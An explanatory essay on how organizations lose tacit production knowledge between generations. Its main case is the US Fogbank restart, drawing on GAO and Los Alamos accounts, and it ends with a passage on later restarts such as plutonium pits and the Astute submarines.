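# How organizations lose production knowledge between generations, and whether strategic competence can be lost the same way

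## What production knowledge consists of and how organizations lose it

Production knowledge consists of the people, records, tools, suppliers and working routines an organization needs to make a product that passes its tests. Organizations sometimes lose this knowledge after they stop making a product. When a new order arrives years later, the engineers have the drawings, and often a working specimen from the old line, but still cannot make another. The best-known case is Fogbank, a classified material in US nuclear warheads that the weapons complex had to relearn how to make in the 2000s, but the problem also occurs outside weapons production.

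The missing knowledge must be something that neither the documents nor the specimen contains. A drawing gives the shape of a part and a specification gives its material. If both leave something out, engineers can cut up the specimen and measure it.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is written down in words, drawings, numbers or code, so people can store and copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so people pass it on mainly through shared practice. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher working in mid-20th-century Britain. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his formula: "we can know more than we can tell." The standard example is cyclists, who know how to ride but, as Shapin remarks in *An Example of the Good Life*, cannot write instructions that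 would let a non-cyclist get on and ride off. Polanyi thought that a skilled person relies on many small details while attending to the whole job, and spoils the job by attending to the details instead. If he was right, an interview with a retiring expert will often yield less than the interviewer hopes.

The phrase "perhaps nobody can" covers very different situations. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

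- **Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if they took the trouble. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. A lathe operator who knows that her machine's dial reads slightly high, and allows for it without comment, has knowledge of this kind. One question would bring it out, if anybody knew to ask.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to say how, like balancing on the bicycle. In a workshop it is the welder's hand keeping pace with the molten metal.
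- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals draw on it by living in the group. The rules of a language are like this, and so is the sense of how to ride in traffic. Collins's workshop example is a master baker: machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but he sees no way, given current knowledge, to do the same for collective tacit knowledge. He adds that most real jobs mix all three kinds, and that they feel the same to a learner because each requires contact with someone who already has the knowledge. A manager about to close a production line therefore cannot easily tell which of the crew's habits a better manual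 would capture.

### The TEA laser

The classic evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, interviewed their members, and traced the knowledge back to five laboratories in North America. The laser was a good case because success was hard to mistake. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working TEA laser made the laboratory wall smoke.

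Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. Apart from the originators, the laboratories in the study learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long stay. Every source laboratory had built a working laser itself, and respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

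The papers fell short partly because circuit diagrams do not show how long the wires are. A builder working from the laser's diagram, which was correct, would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. That lead was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. A builder who had seen a working laser would instead make an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

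Besides leaving out a condition that mattered, the written instructions stressed one that did not. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved profile of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another shaped them roughly with templates and a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. The source laboratories could hardly have corrected the instructions, because they did not fully understand their own device. One of its developers told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

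The study establishes that the existing documents were not enough for competent physicists with suitable equipment, but it leaves open whether better documents would have been. Laboratories deliberately withheld some information. A member of the originating laboratory said that a published article is always enough to show that you have done it and never enough to let anyone else do it. The field was also new, and Collins chose it because he expected it to illustrate his thesis well. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and one British and one French laboratory each built their own version within about six months of the Canadians. In 2021 he recalled that nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory with a working laser, which is a stricter condition than in the 1974 paper, where telephone calls also count as contact.

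An organization restarting an old production line is worse off in one respect. Builders who failed after a visit phoned to ask again or went back, which the organization can't do if its workforce retired twenty years ago.

### Four separate losses

"We forgot how to make it" can describe at least four different losses, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**Records not kept.** Much knowledge is missing from the files only because nobody thought it worth writing down. A second study by Collins, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), gives examples. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had an extraordinarily high quality factor (a measure of how slowly a vibration dies away), as high as 4 × 10⁸. No laboratory elsewhere got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999, when a Glasgow group passed 10⁸ with a Moscow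 physicist working beside them. The group saw that he hung the crystal on a very short thread, which wasted fewer set-ups, and made his exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. Either practice could have been described in a sentence. A published diagram did show the short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

Fuller records, made while the line is still running, would prevent this kind of loss. Collins mentions one unusually thorough article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making the special cutting tool. An American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. A sensible precaution would be to have an outsider build from the documents before their authors leave, and to write down every question the outsider has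 to ask.

Organizations can lose production knowledge when the people who hold it leave. In the 1930s the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it. But according to Dennis, only people who had built a cyclotron could build one somewhere else, and when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. The remedy is to have successors do the work alongside such people before they leave. Archives help but do not replace this shared work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), in a magazine issue about knowledge, describes both a research center that preserves its records and new ways of teaching weapons work.

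An organization can lose production knowledge when its tools or suppliers disappear, because know-how often moves out of people and into equipment. Dennis recounts that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. They are protected against the technician's retirement, but the people who know how the machine does its job work for another company. Similarly, a record of part numbers is useful only while somebody sells the parts. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, any of which can unravel. An organization that wants to be able to restart production would therefore have to keep its special tools in working order, and either keep a supplier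 in business or qualify a substitute while the old material is still available for comparison.

**Unrecognized conditions.** An unrecognized condition is a feature of a process that the product's quality depended on without anyone knowing it. The sapphire experiment is a nearly pure example. The threads that held the crystals needed a film of grease, which one of the Russian papers mentioned. According to an editorial in Nature, Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants before they realized that one member of the Moscow group sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

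An exit interview cannot recover such a condition, because the person interviewed does not know that it matters. Nobody can pass it on deliberately either, though Collins points out that a visitor may copy a habit without either party noticing its importance. That only works when the condition lies in somebody's habits. If it lies in a raw material or the shape of an old vessel, the product will still fail even if the entire crew returns. It would have helped to keep making the product in small amounts with the same people and materials, or to research why the process works before stopping it. Both cost money at a time when the organization has decided that it no longer needs the product.

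### Why generations matter

When a production line stops for a year or two, the people who ran it keep their skills. They may be slower when they come back, but they know what a good part looks like and can correct one another. If they leave before anyone new has worked with them, the organization loses that knowledge between generations and has to restart the line with people who have never run it.

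The sapphire story shows how much contact it can take to pass on a skill. In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement, but another week together in June 1999 did. By September a member of the Glasgow team had reportedly repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present, so he could now teach the skill himself. The TEA laser builders learned nothing useful from people who had only the particulars. It seems from both cases that each generation has to make the thing in order to pass on the skill. If a generation stays employed and keeps the files but never produces anything, the skill may be lost just as surely as if that generation had never been hired.

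Training can also be slow. Dennis reports that the US national laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer who can judge the effects of a seemingly minor change. Even at the height of the Cold War, according to Dennis, the country had only about fifty such people. A laboratory therefore needs to start looking for successors several years before its veterans announce their retirement.

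This kind of loss need not be permanent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned it, reviving it later would involve some reinvention, not just copying. They call this condition uninvention. Dennis similarly estimates that missing tacit knowledge probably does not stop a weapons program, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

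### Whether strategy can be lost the same way

The knowledge discussed so far belongs to people who make things. Many organizations also separate the people who decide what to do from those who do it. Execution means carrying out the operations that a strategy directs. Strategic competence is the ability to choose aims and match means to them, against an opponent or under uncertainty, and to notice when the plan is failing. If the people who set strategy have never executed, and nobody around them has, do they lose strategic competence the way a factory loses production knowledge?

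There is some reason to think that strategic competence can be lost in the same way as production knowledge. A strategist who has read every report but never run an operation is much like the man who had all the particulars of the laser. The small signs that a plan is going wrong may be recognizable only to people who have carried out such plans. But the analogy could easily fail. People may get better at choosing aims by choosing them, whoever carries them out, and little of that work depends on bodily skill. And since opponents and circumstances change, some of what an experienced executor knows will be out of date and might even mislead.

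A loss of strategic competence would also be harder to detect. Collins had the same difficulty when he moved from TEA lasers to gravitational-wave detectors. He told Physics Today that he could tell at once whether a laser worked, but scientists were still arguing about whether the detectors did. Inspection catches the bad parts made by a factory that has lost its skill, but a staff that has lost its judgment may produce plans that look sound until a capable opponent tests them.

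No single kind of evidence can settle both questions. Case records and audits of restarted production lines can show which of the four losses occurred and what recovery cost, but cases become famous because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens. Factory data can measure how fast the benefit of past production fades, but usually don't show where the knowledge went. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as a long gap in practice or a missing teacher, but they use simple tasks and short periods. Fieldwork among weapons designers describes how a group that can no longer test its products tries to train successors. Military history bears most directly on strategy, because some armed forces have gone decades without fighting and then fought. Economic models and the first data on AI in the workplace address a newer way the same loss can happen, in which machines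 take over the work that beginners used to learn from.

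## The Fogbank case and what its records show

Fogbank is used in warheads including the W76, which the Navy carries on its Trident II submarine missiles. The government keeps the material's composition and purpose secret, but officials have published a good deal about how its production went wrong. The fullest account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified summary of a secret audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. GAO's staff interviewed officials at the design laboratories, the production plants and the armed services, and finished a few months after the first refurbished W76 was ready. *Nuclear Weapons* covers schedules, budgets and authority, and reports that batches of Fogbank had problems without describing them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the design of the W76's nuclear components, explained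 the problems in a short article the same year.

### From shutdown to restart

Workers at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1980s. Accounts of the shutdown differ slightly. According to *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, Y-12 closed its production facility after the last W76 warhead was complete in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the weapons complex, puts the decision in the early 1990s, after production of the later W88 had ended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full the NNSA questions and answers that give this date. The complex then dismantled the facility and kept only a pilot plant with a few machines that could make small amounts for tests.

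Closing the line made sense at the time because the United States had been replacing old warheads with new designs, and by NNSA's account nobody had yet thought of refurbishing the W76. In 1992 the country stopped underground nuclear testing, and with it the development of untested designs. In 1996 the Department of Energy began a program to keep existing warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years by replacing aging parts. The laboratories had to certify each refurbished weapon without a test explosion, so they had a strong reason to copy the old materials exactly.

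Work on the W76 began in 2000. By then almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, the complex had few records of the process, and the plant was gone. The Los Angeles Times (1995) had already described a Knowledge Preservation Project in which weapons scientists were writing down what they knew, because they feared that skills built up over five decades were wasting away. But the newspaper reported that the project's archive was kept in laboratory vaults in New Mexico and California, while Fogbank had been made at a plant in Tennessee.

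### The plan to recover it

NNSA recognized early that Fogbank was one of the highest risks in the W76 program and adopted a three-part plan. It would build a new production facility soon enough to relearn the process before full production began, try out the process in the pilot plant during construction, and develop an alternate material that was easier to make. The plan seemed sensible because the pilot plant could make up for some delay in construction, and the alternate material could replace Fogbank if nobody managed to make it.

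The new facility opened about a year late. NNSA had judged that two years of trial production would be enough to perfect the process, so it set the opening for March 2005 and scheduled design, construction and testing backward from that date, with no allowance for delay. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and GAO thought this lack of recent experience made trouble more likely. The contractor underestimated the time needed to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied, and at a late stage NNSA told the contractor to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which meant installing weatherproof and earthquake-proof equipment.

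Nobody in charge of the W76 could settle the dispute, because Y-12 managed the construction and answered to a site office outside the program manager's control. When the March 2005 date passed, the program manager took his concerns to the head of defense programs at NNSA headquarters, but they stayed unresolved. So the weapons complex had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank and was also out of practice at opening any kind of plant.

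A lack of money limited the work in the pilot plant. NNSA ran trials there from 2000 to 2003, then moved funds from the W76 to higher-priority programs, including the refurbishment of the W87 warhead and the B61 bomb. It paid for more trials in 2004, once it expected the new facility to be late. In those trials, staff learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the product, and adjusted them. But they did less of this work than planned, even though small trials were the cheapest way to discover undocumented details of the process.

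NNSA considered the alternate material in 2000 and dropped it for three reasons. Los Alamos's computer models were not good enough to show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests. And NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before.

That confidence is hard to reconcile with NNSA's list of risks, in which it recognized that it lacked the knowledge, the experts and the facilities. It also contradicted what NNSA had learned from the W87, the first warhead it refurbished. The W87 program ran about two years late and more than $300 million over cost, and GAO traced part of the delay to restarting a production complex that had atrophied. In its review of the program, NNSA warned that people who reason "we did it before so we can do it again" are frequently mistaken, and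 advised staff to try out processes early and repeatedly. GAO does not date that review, so it is unclear whether NNSA had written the lesson down before it dropped the alternate material. NNSA did act on part of the lesson by aiming to open the new facility early.

### The bad batches and the missed date

In March 2007, about a year after the facility opened, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished W76 was due that September. NNSA launched an effort named "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for design laboratories and production plants across the complex. It also went back to the alternate material because computer models had since improved.

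Despite Code Blue, NNSA postponed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008, and completed it that month. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA later said that Y-12 had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008.

The delay also forced the Navy to wait until April 2009, a year later than planned, to start replacing old warheads on its submarines, and to replace aging parts in those warheads. NNSA planned to build more warheads per year than before to finish on the original date. Its production officials warned GAO that they might not manage this without extra resources, or if anything else went wrong in production. In August 2009 NNSA was still answering questions about late deliveries to the Navy, and denied that Fogbank was the cause. According to The War Zone, NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished warheads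 in 2018.

### What the $69 million paid for

GAO put the cost overrun from Fogbank at $69 million. Only $22 million of this went to solving the production problems, and another $23 million went to developing the alternate material. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles finished warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008 because it had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the $23 million for the alternate material twice.

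The largest item was thus the cost of keeping Pantex on standby while it waited for Fogbank. Part of that money maintained the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads, so NNSA was paying to prevent at Pantex the kind of loss it was trying to repair at Y-12. The Pantex figure cannot be used to estimate what it would have cost to keep the Fogbank crew in practice through the 1990s, because it covers a whole assembly plant and GAO does not separate the cost of maintaining skills from the rest.

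Letting the skill lapse was therefore not obviously a bad bargain. To keep it, the complex would have had to pay a crew for about ten years to make a material that nobody had ordered. It would probably have needed a new building anyway, because the replacement had to meet modern health and safety requirements, according to the Los Alamos article quoted by The War Zone. However, the $69 million covers only the overrun, not the planned cost of the new facility or whatever the Navy spent on its old warheads.

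The $69 million overrun was small compared with the whole program, at roughly 2 percent of NNSA's fiscal year 2009 cost baseline of about $3.1 billion for the W76. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the baseline rose from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and then fell to $2.7 billion between fiscal years 2004 and 2006, as the planned number of warheads and the accounting rules changed. The lost year is a better measure of the harm than the overrun.

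### Why the batches failed

Los Alamos explained the failure in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in the second 2009 issue of its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone summarizes the article and quotes it briefly. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed it from historical records and ran it in the new facility. The product was purer than the old Fogbank, but the material needed the old level of impurity to work as intended in the existing warhead designs. NNSA therefore changed the process to restore that level and certified the revised process in 2008.

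According to other summaries of the same article, the modern purification removed more of one impurity than the old method had, and a later production step had depended on that impurity. The original team had never documented, tested for or controlled it. The new team now adds it deliberately in a separate step and monitors the amount.

If these accounts are right, the impurity was an unrecognized condition, like the grease on the sapphire threads in Collins's study. Good practice also made it more likely to be lost, because a chemist who has a better way to purify an ingredient will normally use it. A specification written by people who didn't know about the impurity would not have included a warning against removing it.

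Therefore, neither better records of what the first team knew nor interviews at Y-12 in 1995 would have revealed the answer. Rehiring the whole team in 2006 might not have helped much either, though they might have noticed sooner that the material looked or behaved differently than they remembered.

Records of what the team did, such as a log of each incoming shipment's purity or samples kept from each stage of the old process, could have held the answer even though nobody at the time saw why purity mattered. An investigator comparing old and new measurements would have had a short list of differences to examine. The old files may even have recorded the symptom, since according to the same summaries, the new team saw production failures similar to ones the original scientists had noted. An exact copy of the old process, including its cruder purification, might also have worked without anyone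 understanding why. The restart combined old instructions with a modern step, which is natural after a long break but is also the most likely way to lose a condition nobody has recognized.

The article's title is slightly misleading, because Los Alamos and Y-12 regained the ability to make Fogbank and also learned why it worked, which the first team had not known.

### Whether NNSA forgot the recipe

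GAO wrote that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. NNSA rejected this in its question-and-answer list of August 2009, saying that it had not lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said that it had to create a production capability from scratch, met the difficulties expected with a complex material, and found the task harder because experienced people had retired.

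Both bodies describe a dismantled plant, a departed workforce and a difficult restart, and they hardly disagree about what happened. They dispute whether an organization in that position still has the knowledge. Most of the dispute is about the difference between explicit knowledge and production knowledge. NNSA has a point if "the recipe" means a set of instructions, since its staff did reconstruct a process from historical records. But NNSA plainly did not have the recipe in March 2007 if the term means the ability to produce Fogbank that works.

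Nobody had known that the impurity mattered, so NNSA could not have forgotten it, and its denial is literally true on the most important point. GAO's explanation is incomplete for the same reason, since even with full records and a full staff, the new facility might have produced material that was too pure. But if difficulties like these are normal whenever anyone starts making a complex material, as NNSA argued, it should have allowed for delay in its schedule, and it did not.

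NNSA's statements also changed with the audience. In December 2008 its second-in-command, William Ostendorff, replied to the classified version of the audit. He wrote that NNSA generally agreed with it, and conceded that the agency had not fully carried out its plan for reducing risk for one unnamed weapon system because of its spending priorities. His public letter did not dispute the loss of knowledge, although NNSA sent further comments in secret. The denial came eight months later, when the press and some members of Congress were asking about Fogbank. In its list of answers, NNSA claims four times that the new material is at least as good as the old, which makes the list look more like public relations than a technical record.

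NNSA also declared in that list that all issues with Fogbank production were resolved. The technical problem does seem to have been resolved, but production stopped again on December 16, 2014, when a chemical spill shut the Y-12 facility that makes Fogbank. The head of the contractor expected to restart it within days, but Jacobson (2015) reported in *At Oak Ridge* that the facility was still closed in January and that NNSA had set no date for reopening it. According to The War Zone, the restart took months. This stoppage did not involve lost knowledge, but it shows that people who know how to make a material also need a working plant.

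### The late facility and the bad batches

GAO's central charge is that NNSA had a reasonable plan but did not carry it out. Its best evidence is that the new facility opened about a year late and the first refurbished warhead was also about a year late.

The dates support GAO more strongly than that remark suggests. NNSA had planned to open the facility in March 2005 and finish the first warhead two and a half years later, in September 2007. The facility opened in about March 2006, and the first warhead followed in September 2008, again about two and a half years later. NNSA had therefore allowed about enough time to relearn the process, find mistakes and build the first warhead, even with a problem that nobody had foreseen. If the facility had opened on time and events had taken the same course, NNSA would have found the bad batches in the spring of 2006 and had good Fogbank by the spring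 of 2007.

The repair took about a year, with the laboratories and plants treating Fogbank as a priority because a deadline was six months away. But if the work had begun eighteen months before the deadline, NNSA might have let the investigation drift, as it had with the pilot plant trials. The time needed to find an unknown cause also depends partly on luck. The investigators might have spotted the impurity in two months or spent three years looking elsewhere, and in either case nobody would have noticed a match between the delays.

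The late opening was not enough by itself to delay the warhead, either. The facility opened in March 2006 and the warhead was due in September 2007, which left 18 months to supply it if the first batches had been good. The batches failed because of the missing impurity, and this delayed the warhead by a year because the late opening had used up the time for correcting the problem. It makes little sense to divide that year between lost knowledge and bad management, since the warhead would probably have been on time if either had been absent.

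It is less certain that the other two precautions would have helped. GAO considers the reduced work in the pilot plant a missed opportunity, and in general it must be right. But the pilot plant could have revealed this particular problem only if its operators purified their material by the new method, in which case the trials should have produced bad Fogbank years earlier. With the old method, the trials would have gone well and given NNSA false confidence.

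Only the alternate material offered protection regardless of why Fogbank production failed, because using it did not require anyone to understand Fogbank. NNSA expected to certify the alternate by the end of 2009, and then kept it in reserve because both NNSA and the Navy preferred to have the same material in every W76. GAO thinks NNSA would have known much more about the alternate by March 2007 if it had worked on it steadily from 2000. That is plausible, though NNSA had a fair reason to hold back at first, because the computer models needed to evaluate a substitute were still inadequate.

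### Fogbank in the argument over new warheads

In 2009 the journalists Walter Pincus and Ralph Vartabedian both used the Fogbank delay to raise doubts about refurbishing old warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted GAO's criticism but argued that it pointed to poor planning and managerial incompetence, not to a flaw in refurbishment itself.

According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed new design. They argued that refurbishment could not work in the long run because materials change and the skilled workforce disappears. Nuclear Watch reads the Los Alamos article as proof that NNSA only needed to give Fogbank production some emphasis.

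There is good evidence that officials connected Fogbank with the new warhead. Arms Control Wonk's *FOGBANK* (2008), a blog post by the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis, collects remarks by Thomas D'Agostino, then the head of NNSA. D'Agostino spoke to House and Senate committees in March 2007, the same month that NNSA found the bad batches, and to a Washington audience that June. He described a material that was complicated, expensive and hazardous to make, and admitted that NNSA was "not out of the woods yet". He argued that the replacement warhead would let the weapons complex stop making it.

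In these remarks, however, D'Agostino argued from cost and danger, not from a claim that the complex had forgotten how to make Fogbank. His argument does not depend on how well NNSA managed the restart. Designers refurbishing an old warhead are tied to choices made decades ago, but in a new warhead they can use materials that are safer and easier to produce. The critics' point about political use is also weaker for 2009 than for 2007, because the Center itself thought that the concerns of the senators then pressing for new weapons went far beyond Fogbank.

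Nuclear Watch New Mexico is right that NNSA recovered Fogbank without a new warhead, so refurbishment was not bound to fail on this material. But "some emphasis" understates the work. NNSA gave Fogbank the highest emphasis it could in 2007 and still missed the deadline, because the engineers first had to discover a condition that no one had ever recognized. A team facing a different unrecognized condition might need much longer.

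GAO thought the case weakened the arguments both for refurbishing old warheads and for building new ones. It wrote that if NNSA could not follow its own procedures when refurbishing existing weapons, there was reason to doubt that it could design and produce a new one. A new warhead would avoid Fogbank, but the nuclear weapons complex would have to learn to make whatever replaced it, with the same managers and without test explosions. Congress stopped funding the proposed new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, in 2008, so the complex's ability to produce it was never tested.

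### How far one case reaches

The Fogbank case shows that this kind of loss can happen even under favourable conditions. NNSA had money, national laboratories, historical records, a pilot plant and seven years' notice, and it had correctly identified the risk at the start. It still made bad material, for a reason no one had anticipated. A well-funded organization therefore cannot always restart a process from its files. Such losses are not always permanent, however, since the repair took about a year.

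One case cannot show how often this happens, and Fogbank is especially unsuitable for estimating the frequency because GAO's auditors chose to report the technical problems that had most affected cost, schedule and performance. Refurbishing a W76 also meant making or buying many other parts, and the report leaves out those that came out right the first time. Some of them may have been out of production just as long.

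The B61 bomb, the other weapon in GAO's audit, shows how easily a similar loss can go unnoticed. NNSA planned to reuse a plastic from the old bombs, but found that it did not work properly under certain conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better material, but could not make one that held its shape. The military eventually dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic. NNSA no longer made that plastic, so it took what it needed from other B61 bombs that it was dismantling. The government had meanwhile cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds, and the program finished on schedule. Because the complex had old stock to draw on, no one had to find out whether it could make the plastic again. If there had been enough old Fogbank to reuse, the missing impurity might never have been discovered.

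Secrecy limits the conclusions further, because outsiders cannot examine the batches, repeat the purification or interview the original crew. They must rely on a laboratory that took part in the repair for the explanation of the failure, and on the agency that makes the new Fogbank for the assurance that it works. There is no particular reason to doubt either, and the impurity would be an awkward explanation for the laboratory to invent.

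GAO has continued to use Fogbank as a precedent. In March 2020 one of its directors, Allison Bawden, cited the delay at a congressional hearing when she warned that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. The comparison is a good reason to start trials early and leave time for failure, but it does not show how likely the same problems are with the explosives or with other products that have had long production breaks, such as plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Estimating that likelihood would require a list of restarts that someone compiled before knowing which had failed.

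## Restarts of plutonium pits, a submarine, a missile and a heat shield

The United States stopped making plutonium pits in 1989 and is still trying to make them in quantity again. Britain went so long without designing a nuclear submarine that it hired American designers to help finish the next one. Raytheon, a US weapons maker, brought back engineers in their seventies to show its staff how to build the Stinger missile. NASA remade the Apollo heat-shield material for a new capsule, and pieces of it broke off on the way back from the Moon. Lost knowledge is only one of several possible explanations for these four cases, despite their resemblance to Fogbank, because the product, the contractor or the customer also changed during each gap.

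### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made pits in large numbers during the Cold War. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over environmental violations, and production stopped later that year and never resumed. Because the closure was unplanned, officials had little chance to prepare another site. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress*, the country did not make pits for the stockpile again until fiscal year 2007, and then it made only 11 a year.

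The new pits came from Los Alamos, which already had a plutonium building, PF-4. Los Alamos cast the plutonium in molds rather than rolling it into sheets and pressing them into shape, as Rocky Flats had. Making one pit takes about three months, during which chemists test an average of 22 samples from it. A pit line therefore needs a chemistry laboratory, as well as inspection equipment and a system for treating radioactive waste.

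The change of process makes it hard to say how much of the 18 years went to relearning. Los Alamos staff had to learn to cast pits that the weapon designers would accept without a test explosion. They would have had to learn much of this even if every Rocky Flats worker had moved to New Mexico, because those workers had used a different process.

After 2007 Los Alamos knew how to make pits, but its output did not grow. The Congressional Research Service mostly blames a shortage of suitable buildings. The Department of Energy proposed several larger plants after 1989 but completed none. In 2005 Congress rejected one that would have made at least 125 pits a year, because it thought that was too many. In 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, partly to save money. Another new laboratory building there had room for the chemical tests, but safety rules limited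 it to 26 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, and testing for 80 pits a year would take 500 to 1,000 grams.

Congress also had a good reason to wait. In 2003 scientists thought that a pit would last 45 to 60 years. A 2007 study raised the figure to more than 100 years for most pits, and a 2012 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised it to 150. Los Alamos cautioned in 2013 that some of the planned aging studies had not been done, so the longest estimates were uncertain. Still, a country whose pits will last a century needs to make very few, so low output was partly a choice for much of this period.

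Los Alamos then had its own break in production. In 2013 its director halted most work in PF-4 because staff were not reliably following the rules that prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction, and full operations took several years to return. The laboratory did not complete its next pit for the stockpile, for a new warhead called the W87-1, until late 2024. Making that pit meant restarting production for the second time, with a different pit design and after a gap of more than ten years.

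Production since then is difficult to assess. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the law required Los Alamos to make at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. An NNSA spokesman would not tell the newspaper whether the laboratory had met the requirement, because the answer was classified. The laboratory almost certainly missed the first target, because the first W87-1 pit came after fiscal year 2024 ended in September 2024. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*.

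Wright's goal of 80 pits a year by 2030 looks out of reach. NNSA's plan, as GAO described it in January 2023, is to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a second plant, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* cites a February 2026 GAO report that puts the second plant's completion in September 2035 and its cost at over $22 billion. Unless that plant opens early, Los Alamos would have to make all 80 pits to meet the goal, nearly three times its planned share.

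The total cost of the restart is unknown. As of April 2026, NNSA still had not produced a life cycle cost estimate that met GAO's standards. It also lacked a single schedule covering all its plutonium work, which GAO had recommended in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

Lost knowledge explains little of the recent delay in installing pit equipment at Los Alamos. The Arms Control Association cites two reasons that GAO found. The laboratory had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. It had also put its resources into finishing the first W87-1 pit to show that it could make a good one, which held up the effort to make thirty a year.

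NNSA is also late on many other projects. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), the combined overrun on the agency's major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and the combined delay rose from 9 years to 30. GAO attributes this to management, vendors and the cost of inputs. An NNSA pit plant would probably be late even if no knowledge of pits had been lost. The delays may also reflect a lack of recent practice at building nuclear facilities, as at Y-12.

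### The Astute submarines

RAND, a US research institute, reviewed Britain's Astute program for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). The shipyard at Barrow in northwest England builds the Astute, an attack submarine. It also built the previous class, the Vanguard, which carries Trident missiles. The ministry signed the Astute contract in 1997, while the yard was still finishing the last Vanguard, which it delivered in 1999.

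The long gap was in design, where by RAND's account almost 20 years had passed since the Vanguard. When the first Astute was ready for testing, Barrow had not tested the first boat of a new class for about 17 years. Employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some people in work but taught them little about fitting a reactor, weapons and a crew into a narrow hull. The surface ships and the Astute also needed the same remaining designers.

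The ministry had expected to save money by reusing parts from the Vanguard and the older Trafalgar class, but many of the approved suppliers had also left the business when orders stopped.

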